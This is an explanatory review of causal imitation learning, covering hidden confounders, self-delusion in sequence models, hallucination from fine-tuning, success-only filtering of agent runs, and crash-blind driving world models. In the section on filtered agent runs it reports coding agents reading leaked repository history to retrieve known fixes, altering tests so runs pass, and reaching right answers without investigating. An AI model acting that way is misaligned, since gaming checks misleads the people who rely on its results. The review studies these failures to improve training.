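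The method was tested on four small diagrams, with 10,000 random systems drawn for each. On the three where copying the expert was possible, the method left an average gap between learner and expert of 0.04% to 0.05%, about the size of the sampling noise. Using every available variable gave a gap of 0.13% on one diagram and 0.26% on another. Using only the variables that the expert used gave gaps of 0.20% and 0.27% on two diagrams. These gaps are small because choosing the wrong variables does little harm in most random systems, but they show that neither rule of thumb is safe.

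### How an extra sensor makes a policy worse

Engineers usually give a learner data from every sensor they have, which can make it imitate the expert less well. In a simulation based on motorway recordings, Zhang and colleagues gave one learner the speed of the car in front and another both that speed and the braking of a car on the left. The first learner's results almost matched the driver's (a distance of 0.0018), while the second learner's were far off (0.2937). The left-hand car's braking depended on the hidden tail light and on the weather, and the weather also affected the outcome. Because the braking was a collider (a common effect of two variables), using it opened a non-causal path between the driver's action and the outcome.

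*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* illustrates this with a numerical example. A robot reaches a junction with two routes to its goal. The exposed route always succeeds in calm air and always fails in wind, while the sheltered route succeeds 75% of the time in any weather. The wind blows on a quarter of the recorded trips, so both routes succeed 75% of the time on average. The expert can't detect the wind, so it has no reason to prefer either route. It takes whichever one it is facing, which is the sheltered route on two-thirds of trips. The learner doesn't know which way it is facing, but it has a compass that is right in calm air and wrong in wind.

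Following the compass matches the expert on every calm trip, which is 75% of all trips. Always guessing "sheltered" matches on only 67%, so training will favour the compass. But the compass points to the exposed route both when the robot is facing that way in calm air (1/3 × 3/4, or 25% of trips) and when it is facing the sheltered route in wind (2/3 × 1/4, or about 17%). So when the needle points to the exposed route, the wind is blowing 40% of the time, and the route succeeds on only 60% of those trips.

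| Policy | Agreement with the expert in the recordings | Success with wind on 25% of trips | Success with wind on 75% of trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 75% | 58% |
| Follow the compass | 75% | 69% | 40% |
| Ignore the compass, take the sheltered route on two-thirds of trips | 56% | 75% | 58% |
| Ignore the compass, always take the sheltered route | 67% | 75% | 75% |

The compass does contain useful information about the wind. A policy that did the opposite of what the needle indicated would succeed on 81% of trips in the original conditions, but a learner cannot discover this from demonstrations that don't include outcomes.

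Giving some demonstrations more weight than others, as Spencer and colleagues propose for correcting distribution shift, does not help either. For each compass reading, following the compass is the best prediction of the expert's choice, so it stays the best however an engineer weights the readings.

### The ant robot and the hidden wind

In *CILBench*, Tagor, Li and Bareinboim built a much larger version of this problem. A simulated four-legged "ant" has to cross a maze by controlling its eight joints. The expert knows which way the ant is facing. The learner instead gets a noisy heading sensor that mixes the ant's direction with the wind's. Gusts also push the ant around, and neither the expert nor the learner can measure them, but this is a separate difficulty from the information only the expert has. In the first trials, clones that used the sensor got stuck near the start, while clones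 that left it out reached the goal.

The larger study by the same researchers, *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, added a humanoid robot disturbed by earth tremors. The backdoor calculation keeps the ant's position, joint angles and speeds as inputs and drops the heading sensor. Doing this calculation exactly for a 2,000-step run took 4.1 hours, and the list of inputs grows with every step.

The researchers use a sliding window as a shortcut. They solve the problem for a run a few steps long, note which variables the policy needs and from how many steps back, and apply the same pattern at every step of the long run. They prove that the result meets the condition if no influence, hidden or visible, reaches back further than the window and the causal structure is the same at every step. A hidden goal that lasts the whole run would break the first assumption. Windows of 1 to 10 steps worked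 well on the large ant maze, while most methods did much worse with no past steps or with 100.

Choosing the right inputs doesn't stop errors from compounding. Behaviour cloning with the corrected inputs reached 88.9% of the expert's success rate in the medium ant maze, where a successful run takes about 300 steps. This fell to 71.2% in the large ant maze, where a successful run takes about 700 steps, and to 30.8% in the medium humanoid maze, where it takes over 1,000.

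The researchers therefore combined the corrected inputs with two existing algorithms that let the learner practise. Causal SQIL gives a reward of 1 for every step in the expert's recordings and 0 for every step the learner takes itself, then trains the policy to maximise its total reward over the whole run. This teaches a policy that has drifted off course to return to where the expert would be. Causal IQ-Learn scores each action in each situation and adjusts the scores until the expert's behaviour looks like the best way to earn the rewards those scores imply.

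| Success rate | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using every sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium maze | 87.6% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0% |
| Ant, large maze | 55.9% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

Averaged over the four tasks, the new methods reached about 90% of the expert's success rate, but results on single tasks ranged from 43% to 114%. The 114% came from the hardest task, where the expert succeeded 7 times in 100 and the new method 8. On that task, plain cloning with every sensor did about as well as the causal methods, within the margin of error. The new methods also practiced for up to two million steps in the simulator, while cloning used only recordings.

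The ant results are much clearer, but they depend on a change in the wind. While the wind behaved as it had in the demonstrations, policies that used every sensor scored about as well as the others. Their scores collapsed only when the researchers changed the wind, so a test under the original conditions would have missed the fault. When the wind distorted the compass only slightly, one method did a little better with the compass than without it in the medium maze (80.5% against 76.6%). Dropping a sensor removes information, so it helps only if the sensor is misleading enough.

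The researchers supplied the causal diagram, which they knew because they had built the simulator. The learner did not discover for itself that the compass was misleading. If the diagram is missing an arrow, the procedure can choose the wrong inputs, and the demonstrations may not reveal the error. Kumor and colleagues regard this need for outside knowledge as unavoidable when some variables are hidden. In the ant maze, even the correct diagram does not guarantee good results, because the learner lacks the body's orientation and so the full condition fails. The good results there are an experimental finding.

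### When a learner treats its own actions as evidence

In the example of the prize and the frog, a learner that treats its own choice of box as an expert's expects a prize every time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. They study sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence from everything that came before, as language models do. When such a model acts, its actions become part of the sequence it predicts from.

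One example has five slot machines. The best machine pays out on 75% of plays and the others on 25%. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%. The learner doesn't know, so it starts by giving each machine a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it picks machine 3 at random and wins nothing.

The learner should update only on the result. The probability of a loss is 25% if machine 3 is the best and 75% if it isn't. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 for machine 3 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 for the rest, so the chance that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to 0.05/0.65, or about 8%.

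A sequence model also treats the choice of machine 3 as evidence, because an expert would choose it 60% of the time if it were the best machine and 10% of the time if it weren't. The two numbers become 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 and 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the chance that machine 3 is the best rises to 0.03/0.09, or 33%. After losing on machine 3, the learner is therefore more likely to play it again.

In symbols, where θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the sequence model calculates

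p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a),

when it should calculate

p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a).

The extra term, p(a | θ), is correct when an expert took the action and wrong when the learner did. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays with the term and three without it. Two of the runs with the term settled on a bad machine, while all three without it found the best one. These few runs only illustrate the error, which follows from the formula itself.

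A larger model or more demonstrations will not remove the error, because the experts' choices in the data do carry information about the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues avoid the error by letting the learner act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each step. They considered the problem unsolved when the learner has only recordings. They also point out that the error hardly matters when the observations quickly reveal the hidden fact.

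### Working out the hidden fact from experience

That last case is common in robotics, where engineers have successfully trained policies to copy experts that had more information. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) set out to reconcile this with the proofs that copying can be impossible. The difference is how long the hidden fact lasts. A brake light changes from moment to moment and may leave no trace in the drone's footage before the driver reacts. But if the hidden fact stays the same for a whole run, such as the weight of a load or which of five machines is best, its effects build up in the learner's history. The paper proves that a learner can eventually do as well as the expert, on average over time, if the history eventually reveals the fact and the learner can recover from early mistakes.

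The proof covers learners that train on their own runs, either by consulting an expert or by matching the expert's behaviour in a simulator. It doesn't cover cloning, where the learner's early mistakes become part of the history it relies on and can distort its choices for the rest of the run.

One study used a version of the slot-machine game that lasted 2,000 plays and sometimes gave false feedback. The learner that discounted its own choices matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information. The cloned policy matched the expert in some versions of the game and failed completely in others, and a slight change in the reliability of the feedback could decide which. When it failed, it repeated its first random choice on every play and was right one time in five. It did better with experts who made more mistakes, because their runs looked more like its own.

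Swamy and colleagues also tested two simulated robots that had to run at a target speed. The expert had access to the target, while one learner received only a signal that it was running too fast or too slow, and the other received the target 200 steps into the run. The cloned policies performed worse on average when their last five steps were added to their input. DAgger, which keeps querying the expert, showed no sharp drop with the same history, and with enough time it predicted the expert's actions better. The experiment is small, with four training runs per condition, but it agrees with the theory. It also suggests one reason why history has had mixed effects on cloned robots, which is that history can reveal a hidden fact, but a clone may treat its own past actions as if they were the expert's.

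### Answers from writers who know more than the model

Ortega and colleagues open with an imagined conversation in which a customer asks a fast-food assistant what is on the menu. The assistant doesn't know, but says cheeseburgers. That answer becomes part of the text the assistant continues, and it treats the answer as if it came from someone who had read the menu. The customer's corrections never last beyond the next reply.

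Training on human answers could cause a similar fault. Suppose writers answer 1,000 factual questions and look up whatever they don't know, so that every answer is specific and correct. The model already knows 640 of these facts. It can't derive the other 360 from what it knows, but it can learn that such questions get a specific, confident answer. The writers' answers are confident and accurate because the writers know the facts, but the model copies the confidence without the knowledge. This is plausible because *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly taught models the style of the answers, not the facts.

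Several researchers had suggested this explanation of invented answers, known as hallucinations, before anyone tested it under controlled conditions. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that is now several generations old. Before fine-tuning the model, they asked it each question many times, with ten different sets of worked examples, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. By this measure, 36% of the facts were unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

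The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If the researchers stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had hardly begun to learn them. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all, and they had clearly done harm.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy on all test questions, stopped early | After 50 passes | Accuracy on questions the model had reliably answered before, stopped early | After 50 passes |
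|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only facts it reliably knew | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Only unknown facts | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| The natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

Gekhman and colleagues also fitted a straight-line formula to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned).

If half the training set is unknown, a model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half, and about 36.4% after learning the unknown half as well.

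This is good evidence that learning unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning can make a model less accurate, but weaker evidence that it teaches the model to assert things without knowing them. Gekhman and colleagues used wrong answers as a proxy for hallucination and did not measure whether the model became less likely to say it didn't know. A model that gets previously easy questions wrong may have lost access to facts it could once recall. With the natural mixture, accuracy fell by less than two points even after 50 passes.

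Later work supports more than one mechanism. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Kang and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuned models respond to unfamiliar questions with the kind of response that unfamiliar examples had in their training data. This is the most direct support for the imitation account, and it implies that a model would learn to say "I don't know" if the writers had said so wherever the model lacked the fact. But Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that newly learned names become more likely even in unrelated contexts, which would produce false answers even if training taught the model nothing about confidence. Most of these experiments used short factual questions and mixed different kinds of knowledge, so they can't show how much each mechanism contributes to a deployed assistant's invented answers.

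Gekhman and colleagues found that removing the unknown facts from the training set prevented most of the damage from long training and barely reduced performance when training stopped early. In effect, this leaves only demonstrations in which the model knows what the writer knew. Filtering this way requires testing the model on every fact beforehand, which is practical for one-line answers about towns and founders but much harder for a page of medical advice.

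## When only successful attempts are kept

Developers often train AI systems only on attempts that worked, such as calls that ended in a sale or programs that passed their tests. They delete the rest so that the system won't copy failures. But an attempt can succeed through luck or because the task was easy, and deleting the failures removes the evidence that would show this.

### What a clone of the successes learns

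Suppose a firm's sellers decide at random whether to offer a discount, so the full record allows a fair comparison between sales attempts with and without one. Suppose also that the discount makes customers less likely to buy.

| | Calls | Sales | Calls that end in a sale | Share of all sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount offered | 800 | 120 | 15% | 71% |
| No discount | 200 | 50 | 25% | 29% |

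The firm saves only the 170 calls that ended in a sale. About 71% of them include a discount, but only because sellers offer discounts so often. Anyone who listens to the saved calls may wrongly conclude that discounts win sales.

Bayes' rule gives the general result for an action a:

p(a | success) = p(success | a) × p(a) / p(success)

Behaviour cloning on the library learns the left-hand side, which is each action's share of the library. Since p(success) is the same for every action, that share is proportional to how often the action works multiplied by how often the expert used it. The product is 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 for the discount and 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 for no discount, which gives the shares of 71% and 29%.

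A clone with these habits closes 0.71 × 15% + 0.29 × 25%, or about 17.9% of its calls. The sellers closed 17%, and a firm that never offered a discount would close 25%, so the filter helps only a little. When nothing hidden influences both the action and the result, the clone's success rate exceeds the expert's by the variance of the success rates across actions divided by the expert's rate. Here the clone's rate is 0.17 + 0.0016/0.17 = 0.179. The gain can't be negative, so under this condition filtering never does harm on average. The gain is small if the actions work about equally well or if the expert rarely tried the better one.

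That guarantee applies to a clone that reproduces the proportions in the library. A manager who reduces the library to the rule "offer a discount" will close 15% of calls, fewer than the sellers did. A system that always takes its most probable action will get the same result.

Keeping only successful attempts leaves useless habits as common as they were. If sellers mention the weather in 60% of calls and it has no effect on whether a call succeeds, they will mention it in 60% of the saved calls.

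Keeping only successful attempts does more harm when a confounder is hidden. In the earlier example, where large customers got most of the discounts and bought anyway, sellers offered a discount on half their calls, but 170 of the 250 sales included one. A model trained to imitate only those sales would offer discounts on 68% of calls without making more sales. If the recordings show customer size, the distortion disappears, because discounts were included in 80% of both calls and sales to large customers.

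When sellers choose at random, a tally is enough to catch the mistake. In the first example, discounted calls outnumber the others by 4 to 1 overall but only by 2.4 to 1 among the sales, so a discounted call is 0.6 times as likely to succeed as one without a discount. The firm can work this out from a count of what sellers did in the failed calls, without recordings of them.

### Copying lucky gamblers

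A family of methods that became popular around 2021 builds this filter into the model. Decision Transformer, the best known, learns to predict a player's next action from the situation and the total reward the player went on to earn (the return). The developer then specifies a high return, and the model does what players typically did in the runs that earned it. This amounts to cloning the successful runs, except that the developer decides what counts as success after training.

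Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how keeping only successful attempts goes wrong when chance affects the result. Their simplest task has three actions, and the recorded player chose each a third of the time. One action always earns 1. Another is a gamble that earns 1 half the time but averages −2.5 because of its losses. The third, also a gamble, never earns exactly 1.

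In 300 recorded runs, about 150 earn exactly 1. Of these, 100 come from the sure action and 50 from the losing gamble. A model asked for a return of 1 therefore takes the gamble a third of the time and averages 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5) = −0.17, although always taking the sure action would earn 1 every time. More data of the same kind would not change the two-to-one ratio.

Paster and colleagues proved when a filter is safe. Let h be everything that has happened so far, including the latest action, and let s be the next situation. The filter is safe if

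p(s | h) = p(s | h, the run passed the filter)

at every step. In other words, the world must respond to an action in the selected runs just as it does in all the runs. The losing gamble breaks this rule, because it wins half the time in the full record and every time among the runs that earned 1. With unlimited data, a clone of the filtered runs reliably reaches the goal if the condition holds, and it can't do so if the condition fails. A developer may therefore select runs by what the player did, but not by how the dice fell.

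Their method, called ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of runs in which the player behaved similarly. It has three stages:

1. One network sorts the runs into groups, while a second tries to predict the next situation from the history and the group label. Training rewards the first network for labels that help to predict the player's actions, and penalises it for labels that help to predict the world's responses. The labels then carry information about choices and not about luck.
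2. The method calculates the average return of each group.
3. A policy learns to predict actions from the situation and the group's average. A developer who wants a high return now asks for a high average.

In the gambling task, a good grouping puts all the runs with the same action together. Winning and losing gambles then share a label, and their average of −2.5 shows that gambling is a poor choice.

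The researchers also built two harder tasks. In Connect Four, the opponent neglects the rightmost column 20% of the time, and some of the recorded games come from a player who always drops pieces there. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, the player gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. They compared ESPER with return conditioning (the Decision Transformer approach) and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which cautiously estimates the reward each action leads to. The best possible average on every task is 1.

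| Task | Return conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

These are each method's best scores, averaged over three training runs. The Connect Four score for return conditioning conflicts with the paper's text, which says the method never averaged more than 0.2 on that game. ESPER scores higher either way, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On 2048, return conditioning did no better with all 5 million recorded frames than with 5% of them.

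CQL avoids this mistake on the gambling task because it learns from losses as well as wins. ESPER also needs the losses, so neither method can correct for the missing failures in a dataset that keeps only successes. ESPER also has to learn an accurate model of how the world responds, and its adversarial training is sensitive to settings.

### When a filter on results is harmless

This fault didn't show up in most benchmarks of the time. Simulated walking robots and Atari games respond to the same action in nearly the same way every time, so a sequence of moves that succeeded once will usually succeed again. In the formula, p(success | a) is then either 1 or 0, and filtering removes every action that doesn't work.

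A predictable task can look random to a learner that is missing information, such as the sound of a horn. Paster and colleagues include driving and conversation among tasks that are random, either inherently or because of missing information. Keeping only successful attempts is therefore less safe when information is hidden, as it is when the task itself is random.

Chance also stops mattering if developers have many attempts at the same situation and judge each action by its average result. Extra attempts don't help if developers still judge each attempt by its own result. Discounts would appear in 71% of the successes in a library drawn from a million sales calls, just as they do in the library drawn from 1,000.

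A stricter filter comes closer to judging an approach by its average result. Suppose the firm could test the same approach on three similar customers and saved it only if all three bought. The odds of a discount in the library would then be 4 × 0.6³, or 0.86 to 1, instead of 2.4 to 1, so 46% of the saved calls would include a discount. The firm could get the same effect by repeatedly letting the clone make new calls, saving its successes and training it on them. Each round multiplies the odds by 0.6, so after ten rounds the clone would offer a discount on about 2% of calls.

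Repeating the filtering doesn't remove a useless habit, though. The clone that learned to offer discounts on 68% of calls because large customers used to get them can't see customer size. Its discounts are therefore equally common in successful and failed calls, so further filtering leaves the rate at 68%.

### Why top performers can be poor models

Research on management has described the same problem. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) argues that managers learn mostly from firms that survive, because failed firms disappear from view. Risky practices can then look effective even if they do no good on average, because they produce many of the best results and managers don't see the worst ones.

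Suppose 100 firms adopt a bold strategy and 100 a cautious one. Half the bold firms earn 30%, while the other half lose 40% and close, so the bold strategy averages −5%. The cautious firms all earn 10%. A consultant who interviews the 150 survivors will find bold firms earning 30% and cautious ones earning 10%, and will recommend the bold strategy.

Published science has a similar bias towards positive results. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) argues that a language model trained mainly on positive findings learns to expect most experiments to succeed, and may misjudge which ideas are promising. It cites work from 2025 in which adding failed chemical reactions to the training data improved predictions. This shows that failures contain useful information, but it doesn't show how badly their absence distorts a general-purpose model.

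Ignoring ordinary successes and copying only the very best performers can backfire, as Denrell and Liu (2012) showed with a formal model in *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability*. If chance affects some people's results more than others', an extreme result is a sign that chance played a large part.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 salespeople, half of them skilled. In 800 ordinary territories, skilled sellers make 60 sales a month and unskilled sellers make 40. In the other 200, sales depend on one big client, so a seller makes either 100 sales or none. A skilled seller wins the client 55% of the time and an unskilled one 45% of the time. The top 100 sellers will include about 55 skilled people and 45 unskilled ones, while the 400 who made 60 sales are all skilled, so an AI system would learn more from those 400 than from the top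 100.

Kaewtawee and colleagues based their telesales playbook on about 40 high-performing calls, so it could include habits that are just as common in unsuccessful calls, and some of the top sellers may have been lucky. Comparing these calls with ordinary and failed ones would show whether the top sellers' habits are rare elsewhere. A firm can find out how much luck affects a ranking by checking whether the same people come top the following month.

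### Language models trained on runs that passed

Outcome filtering is now standard in training language models as agents that carry out long tasks by running commands, editing files and reading the results. A strong "teacher" model attempts many tasks, an automatic check passes or fails each run, and a "student" model learns to reproduce the runs that passed. Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *FailForge* (2026) treats it as another name for filtered behaviour cloning, and notes that most training pipelines for coding agents discard the failed runs.

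*Marathoner* (2026) is a large recent example. The model Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks with each of three agent programs, and the researchers kept only the runs that passed every test. This left 40,820 runs, about a quarter of the total if the model tried each task once with each program.

Software is a favourable case for this filter, because the same code nearly always gets the same result from the same tests. But luck can still enter through the agent's guesses. A lucky guess that fixes one bug will fix that bug every time, but the student learns to guess, and its guess on the next bug will probably be wrong. In *ML-AutoResearch*, Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026) had GPT-5 attempt 555 machine-learning tasks up to 256 times each. It consistently beat the starting solution on 175 of the tasks, but on 185 others it did so only in some runs, so a single success on one of those 185 is weak evidence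 of a good method.

Filtering also changes the mix of tasks. *SWE-Lego* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,409 real bugs from public software projects and created 13,710 artificial ones. Real bugs made up 57% of the tasks but only 36% of the runs that passed the filter, because they were harder. The correct fix for a real bug changed 138 lines of code on average, compared with 19 for an artificial one. A student trained on the successful runs therefore sees a larger share of bugs with small fixes than the original set of tasks contained.

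Attempts that succeed only after a long struggle are also under-represented. *AREX-2* (2026) points out that solutions that pass immediately are the easiest to collect, so examples of slow improvement are the first to be lost. The student then trains on many correct solutions but few examples of an agent recovering from a mistake.

### What the failed runs are worth

Experiments generally support some filtering over none. In one comparison in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), a model averaged 0.405 across several benchmarks before training, 0.421 after training on filtered runs, and only 0.205 after training on unfiltered runs, which shows that bad demonstrations can make a model worse.

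The most informative test comes from Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, who trained a 32-billion-parameter coding model on 5,000 successful runs, 5,000 failed ones, or both. They also tried a way to use the failures more selectively. Another language model, the critic, judged each step in the failed runs without being told how the run had ended. The student still saw the steps that the critic called harmful, but training did not reward it for reproducing them. The loss becomes

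L(θ) = −Σ w · log π(a | h),

where w is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other, and the history h still includes the harmful steps. The student can therefore learn what to do after a mistake without learning to make it.

| Training data | Bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 7.0% |
| Failed runs only | 28.5% |
| Successful runs only | 30.9% |
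| Both | 28.5% |
| Both, ignoring harmful steps in failed runs | 32.2% |
| Both, ignoring harmful steps in all runs | 29.4% |

The student trained only on failures gained 21.5 points over the original model, while the one trained on successes gained 23.9. So most of the benefit came from something that successful and failed runs share, presumably how to use the tools and work through a codebase. The critic's labels suggest the same. It labeled 7.1% of steps harmful in failed runs and 4.1% in successful ones, so we can infer little about most of a run's steps from whether it passed.

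The 1.3-point advantage of selective training over successes alone is less certain. Slinko and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3 points, but they also found that retraining the same model from a different random starting point moved its score by 1.1 points on average. The selective method also trained on twice as many runs. In a separate comparison that used only failed runs and repeated the training, ignoring the harmful steps raised the score by 1.1 points. However, among 444 steps that people had labelled by hand, the critic found only 28% of the harmful ones.

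Tao and colleagues found gains of a similar size. When they removed about 500 low-quality successes, such as runs in which the agent had altered the tests, the share of bugs fixed rose from 40.4% to 41.0%. Adding about 4,000 failed runs in which the agent had at least found the right file raised it by another 1.2 points. The first gain could easily be noise, given how much Slinko's scores varied between training runs.

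*AREX-2* also keeps failed attempts visible to the student and trains only on the steps that make progress. Its runs last for hours, and the researchers select them by final score, regardless of earlier setbacks. The trained model scored 81.8 on a set of machine-learning competitions, compared with 68.2 for the original model with the same reference notes and number of rounds. This difference measures the effect of the whole training set. The study did not compare that set with a version without the setbacks, so its reason for keeping them is plausible but untested.

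Another approach is to relabel failed runs. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) uses a language model to find a goal that each run did reach, then presents the run as a demonstration of that goal. For example, if an agent was asked for the cheapest red jacket and found an expensive one, its run becomes a demonstration of how to find an expensive red jacket. Human raters accepted 97.1% of the new labels on a set of web-browsing tasks, but they judged only whether the run had reached the new goal, which it may have done by chance. Paster and colleagues' condition applies to goals as well as returns, so relabelling is safe only where the same actions would reach the goal again.

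A particular student model can also learn more from some runs than from others. Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, first trained a small model on the opening part of every completed run, then on the later parts of only those runs whose continuation the model already assigned the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts in their test from 110 to 126, compared with training on all the long runs in full. With half of the long-run data, the number was 122. The method measures how well a run suits the student, not whether its steps were good, so the result shows that the choice of runs matters but not which steps cause success.

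### Right answers reached the wrong way

Keeping only successful attempts especially favors cheating. Suppose a teacher looks up the answer in 2% of runs, which always pass, while the honest runs pass 30% of the time. The cheating runs then make up 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.30), or about 6%, of the successes, which is triple their original share.

Coding agents do find such shortcuts. Software projects keep a history of every change, and an agent's copy sometimes includes the later change that fixed the bug. Tao and colleagues noticed their teacher reading this history and removed the later changes. On a sample of 100 tasks, the share of runs that passed then fell from 31% to 30%, so access to the fixes had inflated the results very little, if at all.

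The effect can be larger with other models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) measured scores on a coding benchmark before and after removing the leaked history. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each lost more than three points, while other models hardly changed. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of fault-finding in distributed systems, also caught agents retrieving the historical fix, and discarded and repeated those runs. Neither study trained a model, but a training pipeline that checked only whether the final code passed would have saved these runs as good demonstrations.

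Honest successes can also be poor examples. *AgentLens* (2026) examined coding runs on 47 tasks and classed 10.7% of those that passed as "lucky passes", which reached a correct result through a weak process. Typically, the agent kept trying changes until something worked, or it finished only part of the job. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% depending on the model, so the choice of teacher affects how many of these runs end up in the training data. The study didn't train a student on lucky passes, so it doesn't show how much harm they do.

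One response is to judge the process and ignore the result. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review each run without showing it whether the run had succeeded. The reviewer could accept a failed run if the agent had responded sensibly to what it found, and it rejected successes that relied on leaked answers or broke the rules. It accepted 2,852 of roughly 3,070 runs. The teacher had completed half of a sample of 100 tasks, and if that rate held for all the runs, at least 46% of the accepted ones were failures. The student trained on the accepted runs still improved on all 12 benchmarks, rising from 41.6% to 55.8% on a test of command-line work. But the new tasks and the long runs may account for most of the gain, and the result does not show that this filter beats one based on passing tests.

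*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027) measured the effect of rewarding the process. Its agents had to find the source of a fault in a database, such as an out-of-date exchange rate that makes a revenue figure wrong. The researchers had planted each fault, so they knew which tables and files an agent would need to inspect to trace it. They called a correct answer unsupported if the agent had looked at less than half of that evidence. Across seven leading models, an average of 18% of correct answers were unsupported.

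Of 326 correct answers to faults that had raised an explicit error, 75 were unsupported. When the fault only made a figure wrong without raising an error, all 105 correct answers were supported. Error messages can name the faulty column, so an agent can give the right answer without investigating. A filter that checked only the answer would keep the unsupported runs, and a student trained on them could learn to trust the error message.

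Kwok and colleagues then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on its own attempts, with a reward for correct answers that grew as the agent inspected more of the relevant evidence. Accuracy rose from 29.2% to 36.7%, and the unsupported share of its correct answers fell from 16.3% to 5.4%. Fine-tuning the same model on recorded reference investigations lowered accuracy to 17.1% and raised the unsupported share to 52.1%. The two methods differed both in whether the model learned from its own attempts and in the training signal. The researchers did not train a model on its own attempts with a reward for correct answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from rewarding evidence. The measure also counts only one route to each fault, so an agent that found another valid route could lose credit for it.

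## When the expert's own choices keep cases out of the data

A good driver's recordings contain few crashes because the driver braked in time. Keeping every minute of footage would not add crashes, because they never happened. By contrast, a firm that deletes recordings of its failed sales calls could have kept them.

If 1,000 pedestrians step in front of a driver over the years and the driver brakes for 999 of them, the recordings contain only one example of what happens without braking. Comparing two actions in a situation requires enough examples of both, a condition statisticians call overlap. Recordings of a skilled expert lack overlap where the wrong action would do the most harm, because the expert almost never takes it there.

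A clone can do without the missing cases as long as it brakes whenever the driver would have. Once it makes a mistake that the driver never made, it needs them. Any system that chooses its actions by predicting their results also needs them.

### World models that rarely predict a crash

Some driving systems use a world model, which takes the current camera image and a planned path and generates a short video of what would follow. The system can generate a video for each possible path and take the path with the best result. If the world model hardly ever generates a crash, a reckless path looks as good as a careful one.

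*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested this on 100 dashcam recordings of real collisions. The researchers gave each model a single image from shortly before impact and the path the car took, but no information about what other road users would do next. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, predicted the crash in 9% and 12% of scenes. A new model, trained on accident videos as well as routine driving, predicted it in 86%.

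In most of the crash-free videos from Vista and GEM, either the car left the path the researchers had specified, often by slowing down, or the gap to the other vehicle stopped shrinking. In Vista's version of one side collision, a van crossing the road vanished.

The researchers blame the routine recordings used to train such models. Crashes are rare on public roads, and the drivers of the recording vehicles resolve most conflicts before they become dangerous. In the new model's training data, 41% of the samples showed a crash. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of those samples. The new model's training also put extra weight on the parts of the image containing other road users, and its accident clips came from the same collection as the test scenes, though from different videos. Training one network with and without the accident clips would test their effect more directly.

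A model trained on so many crashes might predict them too often. On 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, the new model wrongly predicted a crash in 8%, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. On 100 clips of routine driving from another dataset, no model exceeded 1%. Even 1% would be a lot for a warning system, because if one clip in 10,000 were about to end in a crash, the system would raise more than 100 false alarms for each crash it predicted. False alarms matter less when the model is only used to compare paths, because a crash that appears in both videos need not change which path looks better.

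To test such comparisons, the researchers took 200 scenes in which one driving policy had proposed a good path, with a benchmark score above 0.9, and another had proposed a bad one, with a score below 0.2. Using Vista's videos to choose between the paths gave an average score of 0.637, and using the new model's videos gave 0.783. Always taking the better path would have given 0.959. These scores imply that the new model led to the better path in roughly 77% to 82% of the scenes and Vista in 58% to 66%, compared with 50% expected from a coin toss. Because the researchers picked scenes with such a large gap between the two paths' scores, the result doesn't show how much the new model would help in ordinary traffic.

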